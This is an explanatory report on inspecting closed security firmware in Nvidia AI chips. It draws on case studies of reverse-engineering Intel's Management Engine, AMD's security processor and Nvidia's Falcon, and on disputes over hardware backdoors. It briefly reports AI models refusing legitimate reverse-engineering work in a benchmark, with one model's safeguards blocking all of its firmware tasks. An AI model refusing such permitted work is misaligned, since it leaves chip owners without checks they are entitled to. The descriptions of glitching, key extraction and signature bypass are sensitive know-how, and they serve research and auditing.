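The components fall into three groups: those with published source code, closed binaries that outsiders can obtain, and code that stays inside the hardware. The first group includes the Linux drivers and nvTrust, a set of attestation tools. GSP-RM is the clearest example of the second.

threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* examines an early version of GSP-RM that came with Nvidia's Linux driver. A standard tool recognised the 34-megabyte file as a RISC-V program from which Nvidia had removed the names that help people understand code. It contained identifiable code for Turing and Ampere chips and for a generation labelled "Ampere Next". This indicates that the file was signed but not encrypted as a whole, so someone with enough time could study its instructions. Nvidia releases a matching version of the firmware with each driver, and each version would need its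 own check.

It is less clear whether the rest is encrypted. For the FMC on Hopper and Blackwell, the Linux kernel documentation lists a fingerprint, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature, but no decryption key. This is consistent with a file that is signed but otherwise readable, although the FSP could hold a decryption key inside the chip that the driver would never need to handle. The kernel documentation on FWSEC describes the file's layout and signatures but does not specify whether the code section is encrypted.

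Switchbrew, a site where enthusiasts document Nintendo's Switch console, describes firmware for an older Nvidia security processor in which some blocks were encrypted and others only authenticated. Since Nvidia has mixed the two methods within one firmware package, evidence that GSP-RM is readable is only weak evidence that the FSP's firmware is too.

| Component | Where it is kept | What outsiders can obtain | Is it encrypted? |
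|---|---|---|---|
| Linux drivers and nvTrust | Public code repositories | Source code | No |
| GSP-RM | Supplied with the driver | Signed binary | An early version was readable; unconfirmed for Hopper and Blackwell |
| FMC (Hopper and Blackwell) | Supplied with the driver | Signed binary | Probably not, but unconfirmed |
| FWSEC (Ampere) | Memory chip on the board | Signed binary | Unconfirmed |
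| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | No published source; perhaps a copy of the flash | Unconfirmed |
| Boot ROMs | Inside the chip | No published copy | Encryption matters little, since the code never leaves the chip |

The FSP is much harder to inspect than GSP-RM, so an owner could check a location reply more easily if Nvidia put that function in GSP-RM. A licence check that had to run before any other firmware would probably belong in the FSP.

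AMD also distributes firmware for its Instinct AI accelerators as binary files. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, AMD's files in the public Linux firmware collection took up about 80 megabytes and covered more than a decade of GPUs, including Instinct. Nvidia's GSP files took up 62 megabytes for three generations of its consumer cards alone. AMD's source release for its server processors does not cover Instinct chips, so owners of either company's accelerators mostly have binaries to work with.

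### The IBM and Ohio State study

Gu and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside examination of security on the H100. They identified three obstacles. First, Nvidia's published overviews leave many technical details undefined, and its patents use broad legal language that may cover designs it never built. Second, most of the relevant code is closed. Third, the system is very complex because Nvidia added confidential computing to older components while keeping existing programs working.

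The researchers could not watch the firmware run inside the GPU, so they studied its communications. They added recording code to Nvidia's open-source drivers to see which processor each request went to. For closed software, such as the user-level part of Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, they replaced the libraries it calls with modified versions. One was the encryption library OpenSSL, which let them see which keys CUDA used and when. They then compared what they observed with the patents.

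In one experiment, researchers intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor (GSP). Each command has a numerical code, and they extracted the meanings of 1,588 command types from a software development kit that Nvidia supplies. This let them read the log as a list of requests. The log didn't show how the GSP carries out those requests, or whether it also accepts commands missing from the kit.

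The method still revealed weaknesses. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves some information about the commands in memory that the cloud company can read. Someone in control of the server could follow the commands' progress, and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. The researchers also timed 4,394 transfers between the protected virtual machine and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. The researchers reported all their security findings to Nvidia.

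The researchers examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU, and could assess five. The sixth, which an AI developer would probably care about most, is the route CUDA uses for customers' own work, including datasets and model weights. CUDA's closed software handles the important steps there, so the researchers could only offer what they called "reasoned speculation" about how it ought to protect the data.

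### Why a zero is ambiguous

In the study's most direct measurement of what Nvidia conceals, Gu and colleagues examined the H100's control registers, small storage locations through which software gives instructions to hardware and reads its status. The H100 presents these registers to the server's main processor through a 16-megabyte window. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, first with confidential computing off and then with it on, and each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

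| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |

The difference comes from a firewall that blocks the main processor's access to most registers in confidential mode. Customers want this because the cloud company controls the main processor. But the firewall also restricts an inspector who works from the main processor.

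A location that returns zero may have no register, a register hidden by the firewall, or a visible register that happens to contain zero at that moment. These three cases look identical from outside the chip.

About 333,000 locations returned a value with confidential computing off, but only 1,042 still did with it on, so most of them are presumably real registers that the firewall hides. Comparing the two scans can't show whether a location that returned an error in the first and zero in the second is empty or contains a register that only the chip's internal processors can reach. The researchers also only read the registers, so they may have missed some that accept commands but return nothing when software reads them.

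Many of the 1,042 locations that still returned values may be harmless status indicators, and Nvidia says the server needs access to a limited set of registers to manage the GPU. No public document explains what each of the 1,042 does, although Nvidia's open-source code mentions a few of the chip's registers. Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain the exposed registers and why managing the GPU requires them.

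### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia has described some of its internal security work, most fully in the Black Hat talk. Zabrocki, who leads Nvidia's offensive security team, and Mitic, who manages system software, presented a security design the company built for its RISC-V processors. The design includes a separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs on the same processor apart so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the rest. Nvidia also developed hardware features that restrict access to memory, and RISC-V's standards process later adopted two of them.

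Nvidia writes some of its firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that lets developers prove properties of a program mathematically. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that the boot ROM and the separation kernel are among the parts written in SPARK. The boot ROM is a sensible place to start because Nvidia cannot repair it later.

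A SPARK programmer attaches conditions to each part of the program. For example, a procedure that copies an incoming message into a 256-byte buffer would have the precondition that the message is no longer than 256 bytes. The proof tool must show that every call to the procedure meets this condition. In C, a programmer who forgot to check the length could let an attacker send a longer message and overwrite neighbouring memory. Tests might miss this mistake because they cover only some inputs, whereas a successful proof covers all of them.

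*Proving Safety at Scale* reports that Nvidia uses SPARK to prove that selected modules are free of errors such as overflows and out-of-range memory access. Its author, Bristol, works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but also quotes Mitic on the method's limits. When a SPARK program calls code in another language, the tool can prove that the call meets the required conditions but not that the other code behaves correctly, so Nvidia's engineers have to test what they cannot prove.

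Flaws in the hardware can also undermine a proof about the firmware. According to AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021), Zabrocki and a colleague, Matrosov, tried to attack Nvidia firmware written in SPARK. They translated the binary into a more readable form and found a vulnerability in the RISC-V specification instead. The result is a good sign for the firmware and suggests that Nvidia had people looking seriously for flaws. It also shows why the chip must be tested even when a program has been proved correct.

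Proofs of this type address mistakes, but an owner or a foreign government also worries about deliberate additions, such as a hidden off-switch. An off-switch could be free of overflows and satisfy every condition its programmers wrote for it. To rule one out, someone would have to read the program and its conditions and check for anything that should not be there. An outside reviewer with the source code could do that and rerun the proofs, but Nvidia keeps the source closed.

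## How closed firmware is reverse-engineered

Reverse engineering a program means working out what it does from its compiled form, without the source code. Outsiders have no other way to inspect most security firmware.

Reverse engineering follows a rough order, although analysts go back and forth between stages. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages, based on studies of professional analysts. Analysts identify the file type, map the file's structure, find the functions that matter, identify the main algorithms and work out what input the program expects. Throughout, they guess what a piece of code does, test the guess and revise it. With firmware, they also have to get hold of the code first and eventually check the results on a real chip.

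### From a chip to readable instructions

Analysts usually get the firmware image, the complete file that the chip loads, from a manufacturer's updates. Skochinsky (2014), in *Intel ME Secrets*, found firmware for Intel's Management Engine inside the updates that computer makers publish for their motherboards. Some makers had also left Intel's private development kits on public servers. If no file is available, analysts can often use an inexpensive reader to copy the contents of the flash memory chip on the circuit board.

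Neither route provides the boot ROM, which stays inside the processor. Intel had also put common routines in the ROM to save space in flash memory, so the files Skochinsky collected constantly referred to code they did not contain.

Next, the analyst has to unpack the image. It is typically a container, with a table at the start that lists several partitions, each of which holds several programs. Vendors seldom document the layout, so analysts compare many images, look for repeated headers, and check whether a number in a header matches the length or position of something else in the file. Many of the programs are compressed. Anyone can undo standard compression methods, but a private method can stop the work for years.

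Encryption is harder to get past than private compression. Private compression leaves patterns that an analyst may eventually decode, but well-encrypted code looks random, and a 128-bit key is too long to find by trial and error. The analyst needs the key or a way to make the chip decrypt the file. Vendors try to keep the key where no software can read it, so getting past encryption usually depends on a flaw in the chip or a mistake by the vendor.

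A disassembler then translates the bytes into the processor's instructions. The instruction "return from this function" is the byte C3 on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, but the two bytes F8 00 on one of Nvidia's Falcon controllers. The disassembler therefore needs a description of the processor's instruction set, which somebody has to work out first if the processor is unusual. A decompiler goes further and produces something like ordinary source code, though with arbitrary names for everything in it.

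### From instructions to an explanation

Vendors usually remove function names, so the analyst may start with thousands of unnamed functions. Error messages and distinctive numbers provide clues. One module of Intel's firmware contained messages about Java, which suggested that it was an interpreter for Java programs. Its instructions did not match ordinary Java, and Skochinsky spent a long time decoding them from scratch. He then searched the web for an odd phrase from another message and found a published international standard that described the format. This stage takes much longer when the firmware lacks such messages or the vendor has deliberately scrambled the code.

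An emulator, a program that imitates the processor, lets the analyst run the firmware on an ordinary computer, pause it at any instruction and look at its memory. The main difficulty is imitating the rest of the chip, because security firmware reads fuses, timers and encryption circuits, and the emulator has to return a plausible value each time. If no document describes these parts, the analyst must infer how they behave from the firmware. A wrong inference can make the firmware follow an execution path that it would never take on the real chip.

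Automated input testing, or fuzzing, sends a program huge numbers of malformed messages and records which ones make it crash or misbehave. It is good at finding mistakes such as a missing length check, but poor at finding functions that someone has locked. If a hidden command requires a 128-bit password, a machine that tries a billion passwords a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, whereas someone reading the code could notice the password check.

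Finally, the analyst compares the explanation with the behaviour of a live chip. For *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert recorded which parts of the flash memory AMD's security processor read at start-up, then altered one component at a time. When they changed AMD's public key, the processor read the key and nothing after it. When they changed the processor's operating system, the processor loaded a spare copy, and when they changed the spare too, the computer reset. They used these reactions and the code they could read to work out the order of start-up and the job of a boot ROM they could not read.

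Secure boot limits such experiments because the chip normally will not run altered firmware. An analyst can watch how the chip reacts to a change but usually cannot, for example, add code that prints a value from memory. Vendors also lock the debugging ports that their own engineers use, and a failed experiment can leave the board unable to start.

### The Intel Management Engine

The Management Engine (ME) is a small computer inside Intel's chipsets, separate from the main processor. Intel first shipped it in 2005 as part of a network chip, so that companies could repair and configure office PCs remotely. It moved into the chipset the following year and gradually gained more functions, including serving as the root of trust for Boot Guard, which checks a PC's start-up code.

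According to Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, the engine has access to almost all the data on the computer because the chip that contains it carries almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices. The engine also has its own connection to the network port, which lets it send or intercept data without involving the main processor. It can keep running while the PC is asleep or switched off, as long as the PC still has power.

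In their December 2017 talk *Intel ME*, Skochinsky and Corna are more cautious. They agree that the engine can read and write the PC's main memory, but say it cannot access some sensitive areas. As far as they know, it cannot control most other parts of the PC without help from the PC's own software. Whether it runs while the PC is off depends on the model and its settings.

In 2009 Alexander Tereshkin and Rafal Wojtczuk used a flaw in some PCs' start-up firmware to run their own code on the first generation of the engine. The next generation checked its memory for tampering and shut down if it found any. Intel also compressed the most important modules with Huffman coding, which gives common values short strings of bits and rare values longer ones. Decoding the result requires the table that lists which string stands for which value. For example, the bits 01011 might mean A, B, C under one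 table (0, 10, 11) and D, E under another (010, 11). The firmware file did not include Intel's table, which was apparently built into the chip.

Skochinsky, who works for the disassembler maker Hex-Rays, tried to get around this by reading the decompressed code from the part of the PC's memory that the engine uses. The first attempt broke the motherboard. Later attempts produced only garbage, apparently because the memory controller scrambles the data it stores and changes the pattern each time the PC starts.

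Two lucky finds helped more. One image included a replacement for the boot ROM, which Intel had apparently used to work around faults in pre-release chips. It showed roughly what the real boot ROM did. Intel's server firmware also contained two of the central modules uncompressed. By 2014 Skochinsky could therefore read versions of the boot ROM, the start-up module and the kernel (the core of the engine's operating system). But the server modules differed from those in desktop PCs, and Skochinsky still could not run any code on the engine.

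Nicola Corna, an engineering student, studied the engine without reading much of its code. Building on experiments that Trammell Hudson had described in 2016, Corna deleted one part of the firmware after another and checked whether the PC still worked. On the engine's second generation, the PC worked with 84 kilobytes of the 5-megabyte firmware. These tests showed which parts a PC needs, but not what the other parts do.

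### The undocumented mode

In 2015 Intel released ME 11, with a new x86 core and a modified version of MINIX, an existing operating system. The x86 core helped analysts because their best tools already supported that architecture. But the code was still compressed, using tables that were unknown until Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the Moscow security company Positive Technologies worked them out and published an unpacking program.

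The team's best-known discovery began with a setting called "reserve_hap", listed in a file inside one of Intel's configuration tools. Intel supplies these tools to computer makers, and copies had appeared online. A comment in the file gave the full name of HAP as High Assurance Platform, which a web search showed was a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

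When the researchers switched the setting on, the engine stopped responding to commands, and Intel's own diagnostic tool reported "Alt Disable Mode". They then read the start-up module to find out why. In this mode, the module prepares the hardware as usual, then waits in a loop instead of starting the engine's main programs. The researchers also removed some modules that the engine normally needs. With the setting on, the engine did not crash, which confirmed that it stopped before reaching them.

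The company published its findings in August 2017. Intel replied that it had made the changes for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the High Assurance Platform programme. It added that the mode had received only limited testing and was "not an officially supported configuration". Intel sent The Register the same statement, according to the site's article *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch*.

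Positive Technologies thought a government agency would naturally want to reduce the risk of leaks from its own computers. Skochinsky and Corna used the mode to argue against a popular theory that the engine was a backdoor for the NSA, asking why a government that controlled Intel would request an off-switch. The argument has some force but isn't conclusive, because an agency that knew of a way into the engine would have an especially good reason to switch it off on its own machines. The discovery does establish that Intel had shipped a significant function to the public for a particular customer without disclosing it.

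When the mode is on, the firmware also changes a setting in Boot Guard. The researchers could see the instruction that changes it but could not find out what the setting controls, because its effect lay in a part of the system they could not read.

### Running unsigned code

By the time Positive Technologies announced the mode, Ermolov and Goryachy had already found something more powerful, a flaw that let them run their own code on the engine despite Intel's signature checks. They reported it to Intel on 27 June 2017, and Intel published a security advisory on 20 November. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, their talk at Black Hat Europe that December, described the flaw, which affected three generations of Intel Core processors as well as many server and low-power chips.

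An attacker generally needed write access to the engine's part of the flash memory, so the flaw did not make every PC open to attack over the internet. Ermolov and Goryachy used the flaw to activate the engine's debugging port, which lets an engineer control a processor step by step. They copied the real boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, so analysts no longer had to rely on a pre-release substitute. They also completed the compression tables, extracted secret keys and bypassed Boot Guard.

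Intel's update fixed the flaw, but the boot ROM still let someone install an older version that had it. The undocumented mode did not fully protect against the flaw either, because the flaw was in the start-up module, which runs before the mode takes effect.

| Year | Event | Years since the first ME |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Intel ships the first ME | 0 |
| 2009 | Tereshkin and Wojtczuk run their own code on an early version | 4 |
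| 2014 | Skochinsky reads central modules and a substitute for the boot ROM | 9 |
| August 2017 | Positive Technologies publishes the undocumented mode | 12 |
| December 2017 | Ermolov and Goryachy present the unsigned-code flaw and what it revealed | 12 |

The last two findings concerned ME 11, which was then only two years old. However, Skochinsky also found a setting that should disable the second generation, launched in 2009, in the same way. Ordinary PCs may therefore have had this type of off-switch for about eight years before the public learned of it.

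Skochinsky and Corna nevertheless argue that outsiders can audit closed firmware. They point out that researchers found the publicly known flaws in the engine without source code, some of them just by reading manuals and watching network traffic. They even prefer the binary to source code for an audit, because the binary is what the hardware runs. They concede that the work takes a lot of time. It also took considerable luck, because Intel had not meant outsiders to obtain the pre-release image or the manufacturers' tools.

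### AMD's security processor

AMD introduced its security processor in 2013, and the firmware was at first easier to read than Intel's. Buhren, Werling and Seifert could extract and analyse the firmware on first-generation EPYC servers without breaking any encryption. They found a flaw in how the security processor's operating system checked signatures, which let them run modified firmware and use it to extract the private attestation keys of three processors. Anyone who holds such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine AMD server with memory encryption.

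Other researchers had reported similar flaws in 2018, and AMD had already released corrected firmware. But the first-generation chips accepted any older version with a valid signature, so an attacker could bring the flaw back by installing one. AMD told the team that it could not update the boot ROM but could revoke the old versions' signing key by changing a fuse setting. The team examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had revoked the key.

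*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, again co-written by Buhren and Seifert, describes an attack that needs no firmware flaw. The researchers disturbed the processor's power supply at a critical moment so that the boot ROM accepted their public key in place of AMD's. The equipment cost about $42. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the three generations that then supported encrypted virtual machines. The average time to success ranged from 14 to 47 minutes, depending on the generation.

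This access let the researchers decrypt the Zen 3 firmware. They copied the boot ROM from a Zen 2 chip, whose firmware files were not encrypted, and found that it already contained the decryption routine. Even with control of the processor, they could not read the routine's root key, but they could make the chip use it for them, which was enough to decrypt the files. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give an official statement about the attack. *faulTPM* (2023) later used the same approach to extract secrets from the component that stores disk-encryption keys on other AMD processors.

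### Nvidia's Falcon in a games console

The closest public precedent for Nvidia's chips is hobbyists' work on the Nintendo Switch, whose Nvidia processor has a security unit built around a Falcon. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) recount how they and several others studied that unit in 2018 and 2019.

Nintendo had made the hobbyists' work easier by leaving part of the console's start-up code unencrypted, including firmware for the Falcon. Volunteers who write open-source drivers for Nvidia's graphics cards had also helped by working out much of the Falcon's instruction set and building a disassembler for it. In January 2018 the hobbyists found their first flaw in the Falcon's firmware.

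Nintendo and Nvidia responded with updates. One made the Falcon decrypt the console's start-up code. The hobbyists got around this by giving the Falcon false information about the rest of the system, until an update a couple of months later blocked this method. They then found a weakness in how the Falcon checked signatures, which let them sign their own code. A later update fixed every software flaw the hobbyists knew about, but by then they had found a flaw in the boot ROM.

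The hobbyists never read that boot ROM. The Falcon can execute it, but they knew of no way to copy it out and suspected that doing so would take a microscope. They studied it indirectly, for example through traces it left in memory and debugging features that Nvidia had not completely switched off. This let them work out the length of each instruction and the purpose of the most important ones. Eventually they could make the boot ROM accept any code they chose. Together, hexkyz and SciresM spent 300 to 400 hours on this in February 2019 alone, or about two months of full-time work for one person.

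They concluded that no update could repair the flaw, and that it affected every Falcon with the same encryption hardware. They demonstrated the flaw on a second unit, which manages the graphics processor's power. Both units belonged to the Maxwell era, several generations before Ampere and Hopper, so the work doesn't establish that Nvidia's AI chips have the same weakness.

The case shows that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge of unreadable code than an inspector needs. An attacker can stop after understanding the few instructions that matter, while someone certifying the boot ROM has to account for every instruction. The hobbyists could not have certified the boot ROM with the knowledge they used to defeat it.

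### What AI has changed

AI models can now do much of the reading. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes the most demanding test so far, SRE-Bench. It consists of 262 binaries compiled from 19 new programs that average about 17,000 lines of code. The programs were kept secret so that models could not remember them from training. Each binary comes with six tasks, and many have several layers of protection. The models worked as agents with standard tools, including a disassembler, a decompiler and a debugger.

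The table gives results for five of the eight models that the researchers tested in publicly available form. A binary counts as solved only if the model completed all six tasks. The percentages exclude runs that produced no gradable result, mostly because the model refused the work or ran out of room for more text.

| Model | Binaries graded, of 262 | Solved | Average cost per binary | Average score on firmware, of 6 |
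|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | $13.50 | None graded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | $42.50 | 6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | $34.70 | 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | $23.60 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | $17.80 | 3.17 |

The firmware column is the most relevant here, but it covers only six binaries, all from an invented secure microcontroller with encrypted start-up, a secret unique to each device and many decoy functions. The agent had to gain control of the device step by step. When the model developers ran the tests internally, without safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 completed all six firmware tasks in every attempt.

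The microcontroller differs from a real security processor in ways that made the work easier. Its first-stage code was readable, and the agent could send up to 5,000 commands per session to an emulator without risking damage to a board. On an AI chip, the boot ROM may be inaccessible, the files may be encrypted, and nobody outside the vendor has an accurate emulator. AI has made the steps from disassembly to explanation much easier, but getting the code out of the chip still takes physical access, equipment and usually a vulnerability in the chip.

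Even strong models sometimes give wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra fell short of full marks in 126 of its 1,048 internal attempts at the highest effort setting, and on 69 binaries it produced both complete and incomplete solutions. The benchmark's grader checks each solution against the right answer, which someone inspecting a real chip doesn't have. The inspector can still test some of the model's claims on the hardware, for example by sending a command that the model says switches off the arithmetic units and checking whether it does.

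Access to the models is another obstacle. The public version of GPT-6 Astra produced no gradable result on any of the firmware binaries, apparently because its safeguards against hacking blocked the work. A chip owner with a legitimate reason to check firmware could be refused in the same way.

Extra computing time can help, but researchers disagree about how much. Benkraouda and colleagues gave nine Claude and GPT-5 models 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions. On hard puzzles, the agents mapped the program's structure but stalled at understanding it, and a bigger budget or more reasoning effort seldom got them further. Spence and colleagues found a much larger effect in their internal tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8 per cent of binaries per attempt at medium effort and 55.8 per cent at maximum effort. The tasks and settings differ, so both results may be right.

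The owner of an AI chip would most like to know whether a program contains something that should not be there, which neither benchmark tests. The software company Quesma tested this in *We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries* (2026). It worked with a reverse-engineering expert to plant backdoors in real network software, such as web servers, then gave the compiled files to AI agents. An agent had to say whether a backdoor was present and where.

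Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each found 49 per cent of the backdoors, but Gemini also raised false alarms on 17 per cent of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46 per cent without any false alarms. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4* reports that 99 runs, including easier tasks, cost $60.80, or about 61 cents each, though GPT-5.4 found only 2 per cent of the backdoors.

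The newest models in Quesma's ranking date from early 2026, so the results probably understate what current ones can do. They may also overstate the models' ability, because several of the programs are open source and a model may remember what the clean version looks like. Spence and colleagues measured the effect of this familiarity. A lightly modified version of a well-known compression program cost about $2 to $3 to analyse, while a new one of realistic size cost $24 to $31. A vendor's closed firmware would also be unfamiliar to a model.

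None of these three benchmarks included the firmware of a real security processor. An owner could already try a strong model on GSP-RM, the large program that Nvidia supplies with its driver, or at least on the unencrypted versions. At 34 megabytes, even the early version was probably far larger than anything in SRE-Bench, which notes that it doesn't cover the largest programs.

### How long a finding stays useful

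A function found through reverse engineering can be very strong evidence, because other people can check it. Anyone with a suitable PC could switch on Intel's undocumented mode and see the engine stop responding, without having to trust Positive Technologies. A claim that a function does not exist is weaker. The company was "quite sure" that the engine could not leave this mode by itself, because its researchers had found no code for doing so in the modules they examined, but they were still relying on a pre-release substitute for the boot ROM at that point.

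A finding also applies only to particular versions. Positive Technologies examined an unofficial method that disabled ME 11 on desktop PCs and concluded that it would not work on the server and mobile editions, which handle the relevant setting differently. After an update, analysts can save a great deal of work by comparing the old and new binaries and concentrating on the differences, but only if they can still read the new one. Intel, for example, changed its compression tables between ME versions, so analysts could not use a table from one version to read the next.

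Access is often temporary too. In all three cases, researchers got their deepest access through a flaw that the vendor had strong reason to fix, because criminals could have used it as well. Some hardware flaws last as long as the chip, but the vendor can remove them from the next generation. The wait for a new flaw varies widely. Researchers broke into AMD's Zen 3 processors while they were still the current generation, whereas extracting the Management Engine's boot ROM took much longer.

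Researchers could keep studying the early Intel and AMD systems partly because those systems accepted old firmware. A researcher could reinstall a flawed version and use its flaws to examine the system. An AI chip that enforces operating licences must block these downgrades, which would also make it harder for independent researchers to check what else the chip does.

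## Hidden privileged functions and the difficulty of proving there are none

An analyst who finds an unexplained command in a chip can often work out what it does, but rarely why it is there. If the command gives whoever can trigger it more control over the chip than the documentation describes, it is a hidden privileged function. Such a function could be any of four things, though news reports tend to call them all backdoors.

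| | Why it is there | Does the vendor know about it? | Does the vendor disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | To give someone access or control without the owner's consent | Usually at least one employee does | No, because it depends on secrecy |
| Leftover debugging function | To help engineers test the chip or diagnose faults | Usually, unless they have forgotten it | Perhaps in internal manuals |
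| Undocumented feature | To serve a product or a particular customer | Yes | Only to those who need it |
| Exploitable mistake | For no reason, since nobody intended it | Not until someone finds it | Often only after repairing it |

A deliberate backdoor, a forgotten diagnostic tool, a feature built for one customer and a bug can all behave in the same way. Suppose a chip returns the contents of its protected memory to anyone who sends it a certain number. A spy agency may have asked for that, an engineer may have added it to diagnose faults and forgotten to remove it, or the vendor may have built it for one customer's repair workshop. Or a programmer may have meant the command to return the chip's temperature and failed to check that the number was in range. A saboteur would have good reason to make a backdoor look like a bug, because the vendor could then deny that it was deliberate.

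The differences are in intent and disclosure, and most of the evidence about those is outside the code. For example, researchers understood Intel's undocumented off-switch for its Management Engine only after they had read a comment in one of Intel's configuration tools and Intel had explained which customer the switch was for.

### Debugging commands and an overlooked manual

The ESP32 is a small chip from the Chinese company Espressif that gives household devices Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. In March 2025, two researchers from the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it contained a backdoor, and Slashdot repeated the claim in its headline, *Undocumented 'Backdoor' Found In Chinese Bluetooth Chip Used By a Billion Devices*. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands, according to *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*, a notice from Spain's national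 cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Some of the commands read and write the chip's memory, and others send low-level Bluetooth messages that a device cannot normally send.

Espressif (2025) replied within days that these were debugging commands and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet. By then, Tarlogic had withdrawn the word "backdoor" after others disputed the claim, and was calling the commands a "hidden" feature (CNX Software, 2025).

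The power these commands give an attacker depends on the product. Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, explains that Bluetooth software has two layers and that the upper layer sends the commands to the lower one. In most ESP32 devices, both layers belong to one program, which already has full control of the chip, so the commands add nothing. In a less common arrangement, a separate computer runs the upper layer and sends commands to the ESP32 over a cable. An attacker who took over that computer could use the hidden commands to interfere with the chip. Espressif removed access to them in a software update that May, although it maintained that they posed no real threat.

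An AI chip resembles the less common arrangement, because a separate processor in the server sends it commands. In confidential computing, the customer doesn't trust whoever controls that server, so a forgotten debugging command that is harmless in a light bulb could be a serious problem in a GPU.

The second case is the C3, a PC processor from VIA that was also used in cash machines, shop tills and medical equipment. Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'* quotes Christopher Domas, who studied the chip, describing a small second core beside the main one that executes its own type of commands and ignores all memory protections and privilege checks. Using this second core should require the operating system's highest privileges. But according to a copy of the project description on GitHub, it was already switched on in some systems, so any program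 could alter the operating system's kernel.

Domas (2018), in *God Mode Unlocked*, called this a hardware backdoor. He had looked for a developer manual, found none, and followed clues in patents instead. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Unlocking God Mode on x86 Processors* (2019) then pointed out that an appendix to VIA's datasheet described how to enter and disable the mode, and that it bypasses normal protection checks. The reader did not list the commands that the second core accepts, so VIA may have disclosed the mode only partially. The datasheet is the closest thing to a known reply from VIA.

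It is hard to call a function a backdoor when the vendor has publicly documented it, even if few customers read the appendix. Leaving it switched on was a separate fault, probably a mistake by whoever configured those systems.

Vendors also have ordinary reasons for leaving things out of manuals. According to one patent that Domas quotes, processor makers have not publicly documented some control registers because they can let a user bypass security mechanisms or learn proprietary details. Undocumented registers are therefore weak evidence of bad intent, since an honest vendor would have them too.

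### Keys that the owner never received

The ProASIC3 dispute concerned a function that someone had certainly built on purpose. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The configuration can be a trade secret, and the manufacturer, Actel, promised that nobody could read it back "via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is a standard test port on most chips.

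In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) tested that promise. They learned the known test commands from files that Actel's own design software produces, then tried other commands. One undocumented function required a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day by measuring tiny variations in the chip's power use, and estimated that recovering it with standard equipment would take about 2,000 years. The key unlocked many hidden functions, including one that read the configuration.

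They concluded that this was a deliberate backdoor. The function had its own key, which was better protected than the chip's main encryption key, and they found traces of the function in Actel's design software. They did not call other hidden commands backdoors if those commands only adjusted internal registers, because they did not give direct access to the customer's protected data. They defined a backdoor by what it could access, whereas the definition used here also requires a purpose.

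Microsemi, which had taken over Actel, denied the backdoor claim. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), it said that an internal test facility was disabled in all shipped chips and could be entered only with the customer's own passcode. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* reports that the company also said it could not verify the claims because the researchers had not contacted it. The researchers answered that the passcode protected the function only if the customer had also set a special fuse, and that Microsemi did not tell customers about this fuse. They added that every chip in four product families had the same hidden key.

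Security researcher Robert Graham criticised both sides in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012). He thought the researchers had no evidence that the function was a backdoor rather than something customers could disable, and that Microsemi had avoided the main point, the existence of a read-back that was supposed to be impossible. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

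That explanation is plausible for the function and perhaps for the shared key, but it doesn't account for the promise that nobody could read the configuration back. Whoever made that promise may not have known about the function. In an earlier post quoted by Schneier on Security, Graham suggested that Actel had bought the design of its test port from another company and did not know everything in it, although he bet that Actel knew of this function and considered it a debugging feature. A vendor that buys parts of a design from other companies could sincerely but wrongly deny that its chip has a hidden function.

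The clearest candidate for a backdoor among these cases is in the FM11RF08S, a contactless card that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. It is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a type of card developed by NXP and widely used to open doors, and was designed to resist every known attack that requires only the card. Customers set their own keys for each section of the card's memory.

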